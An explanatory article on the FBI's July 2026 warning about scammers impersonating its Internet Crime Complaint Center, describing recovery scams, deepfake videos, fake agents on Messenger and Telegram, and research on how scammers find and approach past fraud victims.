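# The FBI's July 2026 warning about scammers who impersonate it on social media

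## What the FBI warned about in July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that scammers were posing as its staff on social media to defraud people who had already lost money to fraud. It published the warning as a public service announcement on the website of its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects the public's reports of online crime. According to the FBI, the scammers pretend to be the staff who handle IC3 complaints, and they almost always claim to have recovered the victim's lost money or offer to help recover it.

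The bureau described two recent schemes. In one, a scam victim tells the scammers about plans to report them to the FBI. A supposed FBI agent later contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger and sends a link for updating the complaint. In the other, AI-generated videos on social media show a senior FBI leader urging people to file complaints on a website that imitates IC3's.

Both schemes depend on what victims believe happens after they report a crime to IC3, and the real procedure is not widely known.

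### What IC3 does with a complaint

The FBI set up the office in May 2000 as the Internet Fraud Complaint Center. It renamed the office in October 2003 because the reports had spread well beyond fraud to hacking, extortion and the theft of trade secrets, according to the FBI's *About Us* page for IC3. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) reports over 10 million complaints since the office was founded, and a current average of almost 3,000 a day.

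Anyone can file a complaint with IC3, including people outside the United States and people acting for someone else. According to the FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the form asks for the complainant's name and contact details, the dates, amounts and accounts of any payments, whatever the complainant knows about the criminal, and a description of what happened. Analysts review the complaint and forward it to law enforcement agencies where they think it appropriate. They also group related complaints to give police or prosecutors a stronger case than a single report would. The FBI's brochure on IC3 calls this "referral and enhancement". The agency that receives the referral decides whether to investigate. IC3 does not investigate complaints itself and cannot update complainants on their cases.

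When someone submits a complaint, a message on the screen confirms that IC3 has received it. The complainant can save a copy only then, because IC3 does not email one. Nobody can cancel a complaint, and anyone who wants to add information must file a new one. The fake agent on Messenger who sends a link for updating an existing report is therefore offering a procedure that IC3 does not have, but a victim would have to know these rules to notice.

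IC3 does help to recover some stolen funds. Since 2018 its Recovery Asset Team has asked banks to freeze fraudulent transfers before the money moves on, a process the bureau calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. If the money has already gone to another account, the team can ask for a freeze there too. It started this process in 3,900 incidents in 2025, when IC3 received just over a million complaints, so most complainants will never deal with the team. IC3 does this work with banks and the police. In the July alert, the FBI says that IC3 does not investigate crimes or recover funds "through Facebook, Telegram, or similar platforms", and that it never asks for payment to recover money. Because the FBI does sometimes get stolen money back, a fake agent's offer to do so is easier to believe.

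The FBI also tells complainants, "You will not hear from the IC3", but on the same page tells them to expect contact if it needs more information. The bureau reconciles these statements in the July alert by explaining that IC3 never communicates directly with individuals, and that any follow-up comes from FBI employees in local field offices or from other law enforcement officers. SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026), a short trade-press summary, reports that no communication from the FBI about a reported incident will come by phone or email, but the bureau placed that restriction on IC3 alone. A real agent from a field office may well telephone somebody who has filed a complaint, so an unexpected message from "the FBI" can seem plausible.

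### Recovery scams, deepfakes and spoofed websites

A recovery scam is a fraud that offers to get back money lost in an earlier fraud. According to Military Consumer, a US government consumer advice site for service members, the scammer usually claims to work for a government agency, a consumer group or a law firm, then asks for a "retainer fee" or "processing fee", or for bank details, supposedly to deposit the refund. Fraud investigators call such a fee an advance fee, meaning a payment demanded before a promised service or sum of money that never arrives.

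*Don’t trust that “FBI agent” in your DMs* (2026), a post that the security software company Malwarebytes published the day after the warning, describes a fake IC3 account that company researcher Pieter Arntz found on Facebook. The account offered "professional case assessment" and help with tracing transactions. Its advertisement gave its name as Reliable Scam Recovery Inc near the top and as Ic3 Scam Recovery Inc at the bottom.

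Revictimization means defrauding a scam victim again, whether the same scammers do it or others. The FBI also uses the term "re-targeting". In the Messenger scheme, the original scammers are the obvious suspects because they are the people the victim told about the planned report, though the FBI does not say they are responsible.

A deepfake is video, sound or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes are one use of generative AI, software that learns from examples to produce new text, pictures, sound or video. The FBI said in an earlier alert, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), that these tools correct human errors that might otherwise have warned the victim. This applies to written messages as much as to video.

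A spoofed website copies a real one to deceive visitors. Its address usually differs only slightly from the real site's. The scammer may change the spelling of a word or use a different top-level domain (the last part of a web address), such as .com instead of .gov. According to the FBI, the purpose is to collect what visitors type in.

### How the warnings developed

People were posing as IC3 long before 2025. The FBI's *Impersonation of the Internet Crime Complaint Center* describes complaints the bureau had received by July 2017 about emails promising restitution to fraud victims. One version said that a court-appointed public defender had secured £1,459,910 for the recipient, and came with a text file containing malicious software. Another offered compensation of "$10.5,000,000.00", an incorrectly punctuated sum. The same alert describes a fake IC3 page on social media that asked people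 for personal information so that they could report an internet crime. Scammers were therefore already using cruder versions of two parts of the 2026 schemes, the false social media presence and the false place to report, some nine years earlier.

The current series of alerts began on 18 April 2025, when the FBI (2025) said it had received more than 100 reports of IC3 impersonation between December 2023 and February 2025. The FBI also described how the scam worked on social media. Scammers created profiles of women, joined groups for victims of financial fraud and posed as fellow victims. They then recommended contacting "Jaime Quin", supposedly the "Chief Director" of IC3, on the messaging app Telegram. "Quin" told victims he had recovered their money and used that claim to get their financial information.

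In August 2025 the FBI renewed a parallel series of warnings, begun in 2023, about businesses that falsely offer to recover lost cryptocurrency. By then it was describing fictitious law firms. These scams make victims the same promise as the IC3 scams and differ only in who the scammers claim to be.

Next, on 19 September, the FBI (2025) warned that people looking for the IC3 website to report a crime could land on a copy without knowing it. The bureau gave few details. It wrote of "possible malicious activity" but described no actual victim and did not say how many copies there were.

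The July 2026 alert is formally an update of the April 2025 one and has the same title, *FBI Warns of Scammers Impersonating the IC3*. It describes a scheme that combines the earlier ones. Scammers now use fake profiles of FBI agents, and AI-generated videos send people to a copied website with a working complaint form. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* lists the videos and the copied site as new since April 2025. Both are new compared with that alert, but the FBI had already warned of copied sites in September 2025.

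The July warning's passage on how scammers make contact repeats the April 2025 wording almost exactly. The only substantive addition is that some people saw an advertisement. The statement that "almost all complainants" encountered scammers who claimed to have recovered funds or offered to do so also appeared in April 2025, so it may not reflect complaints received since then.

Press reports also made the schemes sound more unified than the evidence allows. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns of Deepfake Videos Impersonating IC3 Leadership* calls them a "coordinated campaign" and quotes Nick Tausek of the security company Swimlane, who said that the fraud now resembled "an official government process from start to finish". The FBI did write that the scheme "combines several exploitation tactics". But the Messenger scheme the FBI described involves no video, and nobody in the video scheme poses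 as an agent in a private chat. Tausek's description fits what a victim might experience if one group used all of these methods together, but the FBI gave no example of that happening.

On 17 September 2026 the FBI broadened its warnings again with *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), which covers the impersonation of officials in general and updates a warning from March 2022, not the July alert. In most complaints, the scammer, usually on the telephone, accuses the victim of a crime or of some connection with one and threatens arrest or prosecution. Other callers invent a missed jury summons or an expiring professional licence. The warning mentions IC3 only as one of the agencies whose phone numbers, staff names and credentials scammers copy. It also notes, as the FBI had in July, that AI lets scammers appear as officials on video calls.

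In August 2026, a visitor to IC3's website could easily have missed the July update. A notice about impersonators at the top of the home page linked to the April 2025 alert, which doesn't mention deepfakes or copied websites. The July alert was further down, in a list of recent announcements.

### What the July alert leaves out

In July, the FBI did not say how many victims there were or how much money they had lost, and it did not update the April 2025 figure of more than 100 reports. IC3's published statistics do not directly provide these figures, because analysts assign each complaint a single crime type and there is no type for recovery scams or impersonation of IC3. The September 2026 alert includes a total of nearly 61,000 complaints over nineteen months, but that covers impersonation of all kinds of officials.

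It is also unclear how many cases the descriptions of the two schemes are based on. The bureau introduced each as a "recent example" and described the Messenger scheme as involving one victim and one impersonator. That account may combine many complaints or summarize one. The alert is good evidence that these methods exist, but it gives little indication of how common they are.

The FBI identifies the official in the videos only as "a senior FBI leader". Infosecurity Magazine's headline places the person in IC3's leadership, but nothing in the bureau's text supports this. The bureau also does not name the platform, although it named Facebook Messenger and Telegram in the other scheme. It says "a social media platform shared" the videos, which could mean that the platform carried them or that the company passed them to the FBI. Infosecurity Magazine took it in the first sense. The bureau did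 not give the address of the copied website or say when the videos circulated, so a reader who had filled in a complaint form that spring could not use the alert to check whether the form was fake.

The FBI's warning gives no name or country for the people responsible. In its annual report, the FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia, and describes joint operations with Indian police against call centres whose staff pose as US officials. It adds that victims of the investment scams also become targets of recovery scams, but does not say who runs those. The Southeast Asian organisations or the call centres could plausibly be behind the fake agents and the fake videos, but so could someone else.

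## How scammers find people who have already lost money

Recovery scammers must either find people who have lost money or get them to come forward. The FBI says scammers impersonating IC3 made first contact by email, phone, social media and forums, and that some victims saw an advertisement. It does not say how common each method was or how the scammers knew whom to approach. Leaked files from a group of fraudulent call centres in Georgia partly explain how scammers find their targets.

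### The original scammers return

If the original scammers sent the fake agent in the Messenger scheme, the agent knows from the start how much the victim lost, how the victim paid, and that the victim meant to file an IC3 complaint. The victim could easily take this as proof that the agent has read the complaint. The scammers would not need to see the complaint to know these details, and nothing in the FBI's account suggests that scammers can see IC3 complaints.

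The best evidence that fraud groups do this comes from 1.9 terabytes of leaked data, which Qurium, a digital forensics organisation, analysed with journalists from more than 30 news outlets. According to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*, the files come from two groups of call centres that persuaded at least 32,000 people to put at least $275 million into sham investments. One of the two, the A.K. Group in Tbilisi, employed over 80 people and stole more than $35 million from at least 6,100 victims in three years, according to iFact's *The Return of the Scammers*.

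Qurium's *The Milking* describes the A.K. Group's "Recovery Department" from the group's own calls and documents. The department's staff contacted some victims after they had realized that the investment was a fraud. The staff claimed to represent the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks. They told victims that criminals had traded with their money but failed to withdraw it, and that the authorities had confiscated it. They said the victim had to make another deposit to release the money. Other staff posed as lawyers and offered to recover the money for 10% of the sum, payable in advance.

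By this stage the group knew a lot about its victims. The staff who enrolled them recorded their age, citizenship, occupation and salary, and demanded a copy of an identity document and a utility bill. A "trading expert" then kept in touch by telephone, often for six months or more, and had the victim install remote-access software that let the expert see the victim's online bank. One entry lists a 63-year-old Canadian's bank, marital status and income of more than 150,000 Canadian dollars, and records that a supposed Elon Musk trading platform had impressed him.

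The method is well documented, but it is unclear how often scammers use it. Transparency International Georgia's *Georgian Dream and Scam Call Centers in Georgia* says that a supposed lawyer or recovery official contacts victims "in many cases", often from the same criminal group using a different script. Qurium, working from the files, writes of "a few cases" and adds that the Recovery Department seems to have had little success, because its targets had no money left and had become more wary. The call centres also avoided Americans, probably for fear of lawsuits, so they are probably not the people posing as FBI agents.

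### Support groups, public posts and advertisements

Scammers who had no part in the first fraud have to look for victims, and support groups gather them in one place. The FBI's April 2025 alert described scammers who posed as fellow victims in these groups and sent members to "Jaime Quin". Anyone in such a group has probably lost money, and members' posts may reveal how much and to whom. The FBI did not say how many of the reports behind the alert began in a group.

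Scammers may also reply to people who write publicly about a loss. According to Scamicide's *Scam of the day* (2025), a post on a consumer blog, they collect names by watching complaint websites and social media. That is weak evidence by itself, but *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of 405 Reddit posts by people seeking help with scams, offers some indirect support. The researchers looked especially closely at any post that named a person or service offering to recover money, and they removed some posts that scammers appeared to have written. Recovery scammers evidently use these forums. But the researchers left out the comments under each post, where a scammer would reply to a victim, so the study cannot show how often that happens.

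A scammer can learn from a public post what type of fraud occurred, how much money the writer lost, and whether they still hope to recover it. Reddit posts usually don't include the writer's name.

Some scammers advertise to victims they know nothing about. Malwarebytes found a fake IC3 page on Facebook that opened with the question "Have You Been Scammed" and carried fake reviews. Few people would answer unless they had lost money, and those who do answer supply the details themselves, as visitors to the copied IC3 website do when they fill in its form. The page was public, so scammers clearly advertise this way, but nobody has published figures on how many victims respond.

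### Lists of past victims

Scammers also trade "sucker lists", which contain the details of people who have already paid. According to Military Consumer, recovery scammers buy these lists to defraud the same people again. AARP's *Recovery Scams*, a guide from the American organisation for older people, warns that past victims are "identified, listed, and targeted again", and Scamicide says the lists sell on the dark web. The leaked call-centre files are stronger evidence than these advice pages. In them, Qurium found that the A.K. Group had received data on people whom other call centres had defrauded under other brand names.

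The buyer may know only a name and telephone number at first contact, or may have a file as detailed as the one on the Canadian, depending on the list.

Scammers can also find targets in stolen customer records. *Data breaches fueling scam campaigns*, from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, describes scammers who by January 2024 were posing as investigators from the Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission. They offered refunds of money supposedly seized over fraudulent trading on the platform Opteck, whose customer database had gone on sale in 2017. Talos thinks the scammers likely used stolen data. If they used that database, it was still useful to them about seven years later. However, it listed Opteck's customers, who had not necessarily lost money to fraud.

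Researchers have put the original scammers' return and the sale of lists into a single sequence. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025), in *Love as Bait*, reviewed 50 empirical studies of online romance scams and built a "crime script" from them, meaning a step-by-step account of how offenders commit a particular crime. Theirs has nine scenes. The scammer prepares a false identity, selects a target, makes contact, moves the conversation to a private channel, builds trust, asks for money and collects it. If the victim stops paying, the scammer may turn to blackmail or threats. The ninth scene is the aftermath, in which the scammer can exploit the victim again in three ways:

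- admit the fraud but claim to have fallen in love with the victim, then resume the requests for money
- run a recovery scam while posing as a third party
- pass the victim's details to other scammers on a list

The first two lead back to the second scene, target selection, where the scammer chooses their own past victim again. In the third, a buyer uses the list to choose targets in the second scene of the buyer's own fraud. Earlier models often left out repeat victimization.

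The script lists steps that researchers have reported, but not how often each one occurs. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan did a scoping review, which maps a field without necessarily grading the quality of the studies, and they cite only two works for the recovery scam. None of the ten earlier models they compared drew directly on evidence from offenders. The Georgian files partly make up for that, although they concern investment fraud.

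### Why past victims are worth finding

Everyone on a list of past victims has already sent money to a stranger. Few people do, even among those who show an interest in a scam. According to Qurium, only one in 14 people who registered on the fake investment platforms made a first deposit. But a past victim may have no money left to take, as the Recovery Department found.

Past victims also want their money back, which a scammer can easily promise, and few of them recover any. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, studied posts about scams against older people on Reddit and on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. Of the 13,082 Reddit posts, 4,254 stated what had happened to the lost money. Only 233 of those (5.5%) reported getting any of it back, and 83 reported getting all of it. On Tieba, 140 of 1,485 posts (9.4%) reported getting any back. The recovery rate on Reddit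 varied by payment method, from 9.5% where the scammers had gained access to a bank account to 4.3% for cryptocurrency and 3.5% for cash.

These percentages don't measure a victim's odds of recovering money. People post on forums because they want help, often before they know the outcome, and in almost a third of the Reddit posts the fraud was still going on. People whose bank quickly reversed the payment have little reason to post. A family member had spotted the fraud in about three-quarters of the Reddit posts, so older people without attentive relatives are probably missing too. Two-thirds of the posts gave no outcome, and the researchers used language models to label all the posts, with some errors. The figures could also overstate recovery, because a post celebrating one may be an advertisement for a recovery scam. Banks and police do get some money back, especially when they can freeze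 a transfer early, but the forum figures fit the common experience that victims lose most of it.

Victims have so little hope of getting their money back elsewhere that they may accept a recovery offer without being convinced by it. Suppose a victim has lost $8,000, the median among the Reddit posts from which Wang and colleagues could extract a sum, and a "lawyer" asks for 10% of that in advance. Paying the $800 is a reasonable bet if the victim thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the lawyer is genuine and will recover the full sum. The victim's mistake is to overestimate that chance, and a fake badge or a correct account of the original fraud can raise the estimate.

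Distress probably makes the recovery offer even more attractive. Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization* and found that victims had more anxiety, depression, shame and self-blame. The harm depended more on manipulation and betrayal than on the sum lost. A scammer posing as a sympathetic official who treats the victim as the injured party therefore offers some relief even before any money is due. Shame also leads victims to hide what happened, so fewer people are likely to hear about the recovery offer and object.

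Chanenson and colleagues found similar needs on Reddit. Of the 90 posts from people trying to recover after a scam, 72 sought emotional support, a category that included telling the story and warning others. Posters at this stage also wanted to know whether they could get anything back. A scammer posing as a fellow victim in a support group offers sympathy, then an introduction to someone who has supposedly found the money. However, the link between distress and recovery scams is an inference. Bai and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at susceptibility to fraud, and neither team measured whether victims in greater distress accept more recovery offers.

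### Are repeat victims unusually gullible?

People who repeatedly lose money to scammers may be more gullible than others, or they may receive far more scam attempts. If everyone fell for 2% of the scams that reached them, someone who received five in a year would have about a 10% chance of losing money at least once, and someone who received 50 would have about a 64% chance. Lists of past victims would produce this kind of difference.

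DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) found repeat victims for *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* through intercepted mail. US postal inspectors stop envelopes on their way to addresses that fraudsters use to collect payments, and they gave the researchers the senders' addresses. The first batch contained 16,903 usable entries but only 2,857 different addresses, so each address appeared about six times on average. After receiving a second batch, the researchers wrote to 4,081 households. They received 934 completed surveys and analysed the 823 from people aged 60 or over, whose average age was almost 78.

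Respondents reported how often in the past year they had paid in response to five kinds of fraud: false prizes or grants, products or services, investments, charities, and people posing as relatives, friends or lovers. The average was 7.6 times. Recovery scams were not a separate category. The researchers estimated how this frequency varied with each characteristic while holding the others constant. A ratio of 1.44 in the table means that people paid 44% more often with each step up the scale, or in one group compared with the other.

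| Characteristic | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought both lottery and scratch-off tickets in the past 30 days, compared with neither | 1.50 | 1.23 to 1.82 |
| Loneliness (three-point scale) | 1.46 | 1.28 to 1.67 |
| Risky routines, such as entering sweepstakes and answering unknown callers (four-point scale) | 1.44 | 1.26 to 1.65 |
| Could not find $2,000 in an emergency | 1.30 | 1.05 to 1.61 |
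| Willingness to take financial risks (five-point scale) | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.22 |
| Seeking financial advice from trusted people (four-point scale) | 1.10 | 0.98 to 1.23 |
| Aged 80 or over, compared with 60 to 69 | 1.06 | 0.83 to 1.35 |
| Living with others | 1.02 | 0.82 to 1.26 |
| Contact with friends and family (four-point scale) | 0.94 | 0.85 to 1.03 |
| Time online (four-point scale) | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.97 |

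The result for risky routines supports the exposure explanation, because people who answer every call and enter every sweepstake give scammers more chances. Loneliness, shortage of money and a taste for risk may instead make people more willing to accept an offer once it arrives. That isn't the same as being easy to fool, and the survey did not test judgement or cognitive ability. Neither education nor company made a detectable difference. The result for company is perhaps the most surprising, since a spouse or daughter might be expected to notice. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may keep the offers secret, sometimes on the scammers' instructions.

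Everyone in the sample came from a household that had sent money to a fraudster by post, so the study can show what distinguishes frequent victims from occasional ones, but not what distinguishes victims from everybody else. Its focus on postal fraud may explain why people who spent more time online reported less of it. About a third of respondents said they had not paid any scammer in the past year. Some may have forgotten or been ashamed to say, and in other cases another member of the household may have sent the money. Because the study surveyed people only once, the loneliness could be a result of the fraud.

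*Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, measured people's vulnerability before the fraud happened. It used a long-running American panel in which 304 people had answered six questions about their financial awareness and worries in 2018. By 2022, 12 of the 96 people with the highest vulnerability scores reported having been victims of fraud since then, compared with 2 of the 103 with the lowest. Each extra point raised the odds by 62%, while age, sex, race, education and income did not predict who became a victim. Some people therefore seem to be at greater risk beforehand, but the result depends on only 19 victims, and most of the high scorers reported no fraud.

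The leaked files also suggest that victims are not a particularly gullible type of person. The Irish Times' *I'll have to tell my husband I've lost all our money* (2025) identified hundreds of Irish victims of call centres in Georgia and Serbia, including doctors, accountants and technology experts. Some had experience of legitimate investment. The call centres seem to have looked for people with money. Qurium describes an agent who quickly dropped a 21-year-old, presumably because she was unlikely to have any.

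To settle the question, researchers would need to count how often scammers approach each person as well as the payments, and neither survey did. For now there is good evidence that scammers deliberately go back to past victims, but little that those victims are unusually gullible. Still, people who have paid once are probably more likely, on average, to pay again than people picked at random, because a list of past victims contains a higher proportion of people who are lonely, short of money or willing to take a risk.

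Learning from one fraud also does not necessarily protect someone from the next. In a Tieba post that Wang and colleagues quote, a grandchild had reported several sellers of dubious health products and recovered more than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The grandfather agreed that those sellers were scammers, but said of the latest that "this one definitely is not". Similarly, someone who has stopped believing in an investment platform may trust a fake FBI agent who calls it a fraud.

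## Fake FBI profiles and the conversation that follows

In the Messenger scheme, a fake FBI agent contacts a fraud victim who has threatened to report the scammers, talks to the victim on Telegram as well, and sends a link to "update" the IC3 complaint. The July alert describes this only briefly, but each step has an obvious use for the scammer.

### From the victim's threat to the link

A victim's threat to call the police probably ends the first fraud, but the scammers also learn from it whom the victim will expect to hear from next. In AARP's *Five of the Biggest Scams to Watch for in 2026*, Amy Nofziger, who directs victim support at the organisation's Fraud Watch Network, says that victims often tell the criminals they are calling the police. She says the criminals note this and return weeks later posing as law enforcement, a law firm or a government agency. She is describing what she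 sees in her work and gives no figures.

The FBI says only that the fake agent makes contact "later", but a delay of a few weeks would help the scammers. IC3 doesn't write to complainants, so a victim who filed a complaint has probably heard nothing by then, and a message from an agent looks like the reply. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) sorts chat messages using Whitty's seven-stage model of romance scams, which also ends with people posing as investigators or refund agents.

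A Facebook profile is free and shows the victim a name, a face and an employer before the conversation starts. If the victim's own profile is public, the scammer can also read about their family, town and work. The fake agent also seems to be on the victim's side, which probably helps. Most fake officials in the FBI's complaints threaten people with arrest, and much public advice deals with such threats. AARP's article, for instance, tells readers to hang up on callers who threaten to arrest them. A victim who has learned that rule has no reason to apply it to an agent who seems helpful.

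The FBI does not explain why the impersonator uses Telegram as well as Messenger. AARP says romance scammers leave a platform to keep its fraud-detection software from monitoring the chat. A second channel also keeps the victim within reach if Facebook removes the profile. For *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024), Acharya, Saad and colleagues posted 25,000 requests on Twitter, now X, for help with cryptocurrency wallets, and more than 9,000 scammers replied. Those scammers also switched platforms, moving from Twitter to email, Instagram or Telegram to complete the fraud.

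Finally, the agent sends the link. According to the FBI, it "may contain malicious code" or may collect more financial data. Malicious code could harm even a victim who types nothing, for example by installing a program that records passwords. A form works only if the victim fills it in, but many probably would, because the real IC3 form also asks for dates, amounts and account numbers. The scammer can use the word "update" as an excuse to ask again for details the victim has already supplied. A request for a password, or for the recovery phrase that opens a cryptocurrency wallet, ought to raise suspicion, since investigators need neither to trace a payment.

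The link is also the clearest sign of fraud, because nobody can update an IC3 complaint. Using Messenger is another sign, since IC3 has no social media presence.

The FBI does not say where the link led in the case it describes, whether the victim opened it, or whether they lost any more money. It also does not mention a fee in this scheme.

### "Jaime Quin" and "Ic3 Scam Recovery Inc"

In the case the FBI described in April 2025, the victim wrote first to the false official, "Jaime Quin", the invented "Chief Director" of IC3, after a supposed fellow victim in a support group recommended him. This takes more work than a direct message, because the scammers have to play two characters and spend time in the group, but it can make the victim less wary. Malwarebytes advises victims to be highly suspicious of anyone who contacts them out of the blue with an offer to reverse a scam. A victim who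 looks up Quin on the advice of a friend who seems to have nothing to gain may think this warning doesn't apply.

Quin's claim that he had already recovered the money made his task easier, because a victim who believed it no longer had to judge whether recovery was possible and only had to tell him where to send the funds. AARP says recovery scammers may also ask for a Social Security number, supposedly to deposit the refund. The FBI does not mention a fee in either Quin's case or the Messenger agent's.

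Quin's story had weak points besides the use of Telegram. The head of an office that receives thousands of complaints a day would hardly settle them one at a time in private chats. A victim might also have wondered how another member of a support group got a senior official's private contact details.

*Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026), reported for the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE, describes another case involving an introduction to an official. A widower named Simon lost $800,000 to "Emily", whom he had met online. He said he tried to report the crime to his local police and the FBI, but nothing came of it. Then another scammer offered to connect him with the Secret Service, which would supposedly recover his losses in exchange for more money.

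The Facebook page that Malwarebytes found in July 2026 was a much poorer imitation of a government office. Its advertisement never mentioned the FBI, and IC3's name appeared only in the last line. It offered help to victims of investment, cryptocurrency and romance scams, promised confidentiality and a "fast response team", and urged readers not to "let scammers win".

An FBI office is not a company, so the "Inc" in both of the business's names should have been enough to show that the page was fake. Perhaps someone took an ordinary recovery-scam advertisement, put IC3's name in one place and missed the other. Malwarebytes focuses on the vague wording. It says phrases such as "experienced recovery team" sound reassuring but give the reader nothing to check, and the offer to trace transactions implies special legal or technical powers.

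According to the notice on IC3's home page, the office does not work with any law firm, cryptocurrency service or other body outside law enforcement to recover money, so the company cannot be an IC3 contractor. The FBI adds that IC3 never refers anyone to a company that charges for recovery.

Scammers prepare for victims who ask for proof of identity. Military Consumer describes people who pose as agents of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and offer to recover money lost in an earlier scam. They send a photograph of a fake employee ID and badge as proof. Few people know what a genuine FTC or FBI ID looks like, so the photograph may reassure a victim who had doubts.

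### How the conversation turns into a loss

The FBI's two alerts give few details about what the scammers write after a victim replies. The fullest record of such conversations comes from a related fraud, in which scammers pose as technical support and offer to restore access to an account.

For *ScamChatBot* (2024), Acharya, Sautter and colleagues posted about 19,000 messages on X from six accounts between November 2023 and February 2024. In each message, an invented user locked out of a cryptocurrency wallet or a social media account asked for urgent help. Posts about wallets got replies 48% of the time, and posts about social media accounts 11% of the time. After filtering out official support services and harmless well-wishers, the researchers counted 11,769 scam accounts among those that replied. They gave the list to X, which confirmed abuse by more than 80% of the accounts.

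The researchers then had a chatbot built on ChatGPT write to 1,087 of the scammers by email, on Instagram or on X, and 450 answered. The chatbot posed as a worried user and agreed to pay, then claimed the payment had failed and asked for another way to send it. The researchers collected as many of each scammer's payment accounts as they could this way.

The scammers usually began with supposed verification, asking which account was affected and when the trouble had started, then for the user's name, location, email address and phone number. Of the 450, 29 wanted a photograph of a passport or driving licence, and 69 asked for the secret keys to the user's wallet. Anyone with those keys can empty the wallet, so a victim who handed them over could lose money before the scammer had mentioned a price. Even when the questions produce nothing to steal, they probably make the scammer look careful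 and put the burden on the victim to prove that they are genuine.

The scammers then asked for an advance fee. They blamed a system bug or said the provider had blocked the account, and claimed they needed special software or an activation code, which the user had to buy. In 161 conversations, they required payment before continuing. Prices ranged from $20 to $5,700, with a median of $150.

Scammers asked for gift cards, cryptocurrency, or transfers through PayPal, Venmo or Cash App. On PayPal, they told the user to choose the family and friends option. PayPal told the researchers that customers cannot dispute these payments or get refunds. The scammers asked for a screenshot as proof of payment and said that full recovery might take some time afterwards. That warning would keep a real victim from becoming suspicious straight away.

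The median scammer spent just under an hour on the conversation. Scammers gave payment details after a median of ten exchanges on Instagram, seven on X and one by email, where many of the replies were automatic. When the promised money failed to arrive, 207 of the 450 expressed resentment. Some swore at the chatbot or threatened to harm the user it was pretending to be.

Scammers who impersonate the FBI may well use the same order, because their victims also expect to identify themselves and explain what happened, but the study doesn't establish this. The scammers it examined offered to restore an account, and few of them could have known as much about the user as a returning fraud group knows about its victim. The $150 median is a poor guide to what a fake agent would charge someone who had lost tens of thousands of dollars. The study also excluded scammers who insisted on talking by phone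 or WhatsApp (131), moving to Telegram (121), or sending the user to an account-restoration link (199) or a Google form (424). The FBI describes scammers who use Telegram and a link, so the study largely leaves out those most like the Messenger agent.

Some evidence suggests that the two frauds overlap. The scammers gave the chatbot 37 cryptocurrency addresses that had already been used, and other people had reported four of these for recovery fraud. Those four had received $56,126 in total, though Acharya and colleagues caution that some of the payments may not have come from scams.

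Newer studies use similar methods on other kinds of fraud. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analysed a system that used a language model to answer scammers by email, with a person checking each message before it went out. Over five months it wrote to 2,638 addresses and drew 1,285 of them into an exchange. The median exchange lasted 4.4 days and the longest 139 days. The system obtained bank accounts and other financial details at a rate of about 32%. The email scammers in the ScamChatBot study gave up after a median of 18 minutes, but a third of them sent only one reply. The longer exchanges in the newer study suggest that scammers who do engage can be patient, and that a long correspondence is no evidence that an agent is real.

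Two other systems work on channels closer to those in the FBI's account. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes CHATTERBOX, which places invented victims online and keeps talking with the scammers who approach them. CHATTERBOX could not use Telegram, so it suggested another app when a scammer asked to use it. *Anansi* (2026) presents a system that talks with people who advertise fake jobs, using Telegram, WhatsApp and text messages. Neither project set out to study FBI impersonation.

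None of the bait users in the ScamChatBot study ever paid, so the conversations don't cover what happens after a first payment. A criminal case in Tennessee gives some idea. According to the Justice Department's *Atlanta Man Sentenced To 14 Years For Conspiracy* (2026), Joshua Aaron Holmes and others posed as federal agents and promised to help elderly victims recover money they had lost through investments. The victims paid fake fees, taxes and court costs and got nothing back. A jury convicted Holmes, and in June 2026 the judge sentenced him to 168 months in prison and ordered him to repay $936,215.

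Charges for taxes and court costs sound plausible because real legal proceedings involve both. A victim who pays the first charge and refuses the second gives up that money as well as the original loss, so each payment makes the next easier to justify. AARP lists other pretexts, such as a fee for filing complaint paperwork or a promise to speed up the reimbursement.

A scammer who has used the FBI's name to offer help can also use it to threaten. The Justice Department has described a romance-scam group whose members impersonated celebrities, then posed as senior officials, including a former FBI director and a former attorney general. They told victims to pay fees and fines to halt investigations that the celebrities had supposedly started. The FBI does not report such threats in the Messenger scheme, but any identity documents and financial details a victim gives a fake agent would help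 a scammer make them.

### How many people cooperate with a fake official?

Complaints come only from people who noticed the fraud and reported it, so they cannot show how many of the people scammers approach are taken in. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, measured this directly by running an imitation scam on 644 people from a long-term study of ageing in the Chicago area. The participants' average age was almost 86, and the researchers did not tell them about the experiment beforehand.

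The researchers invented an agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, which supposedly looked after files essential to Social Security and Medicare benefits. In October and November 2021 they sent each participant two letters about suspicious activity on their file, with a phone number and a website. They also emailed the message twice to the 223 people whose email addresses they had. A live caller tried each person twice by phone to ask whether a change to the account was legitimate and to request personal information.

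Most people, 441 of the 644, neither answered nor called in. Another 97 took part in a call but showed scepticism, for example by asking what the agency was or refusing to cooperate. The remaining 106, or 16.4%, engaged without scepticism. Nearly three-quarters of those, or about 12% of all participants, gave personal information. Close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

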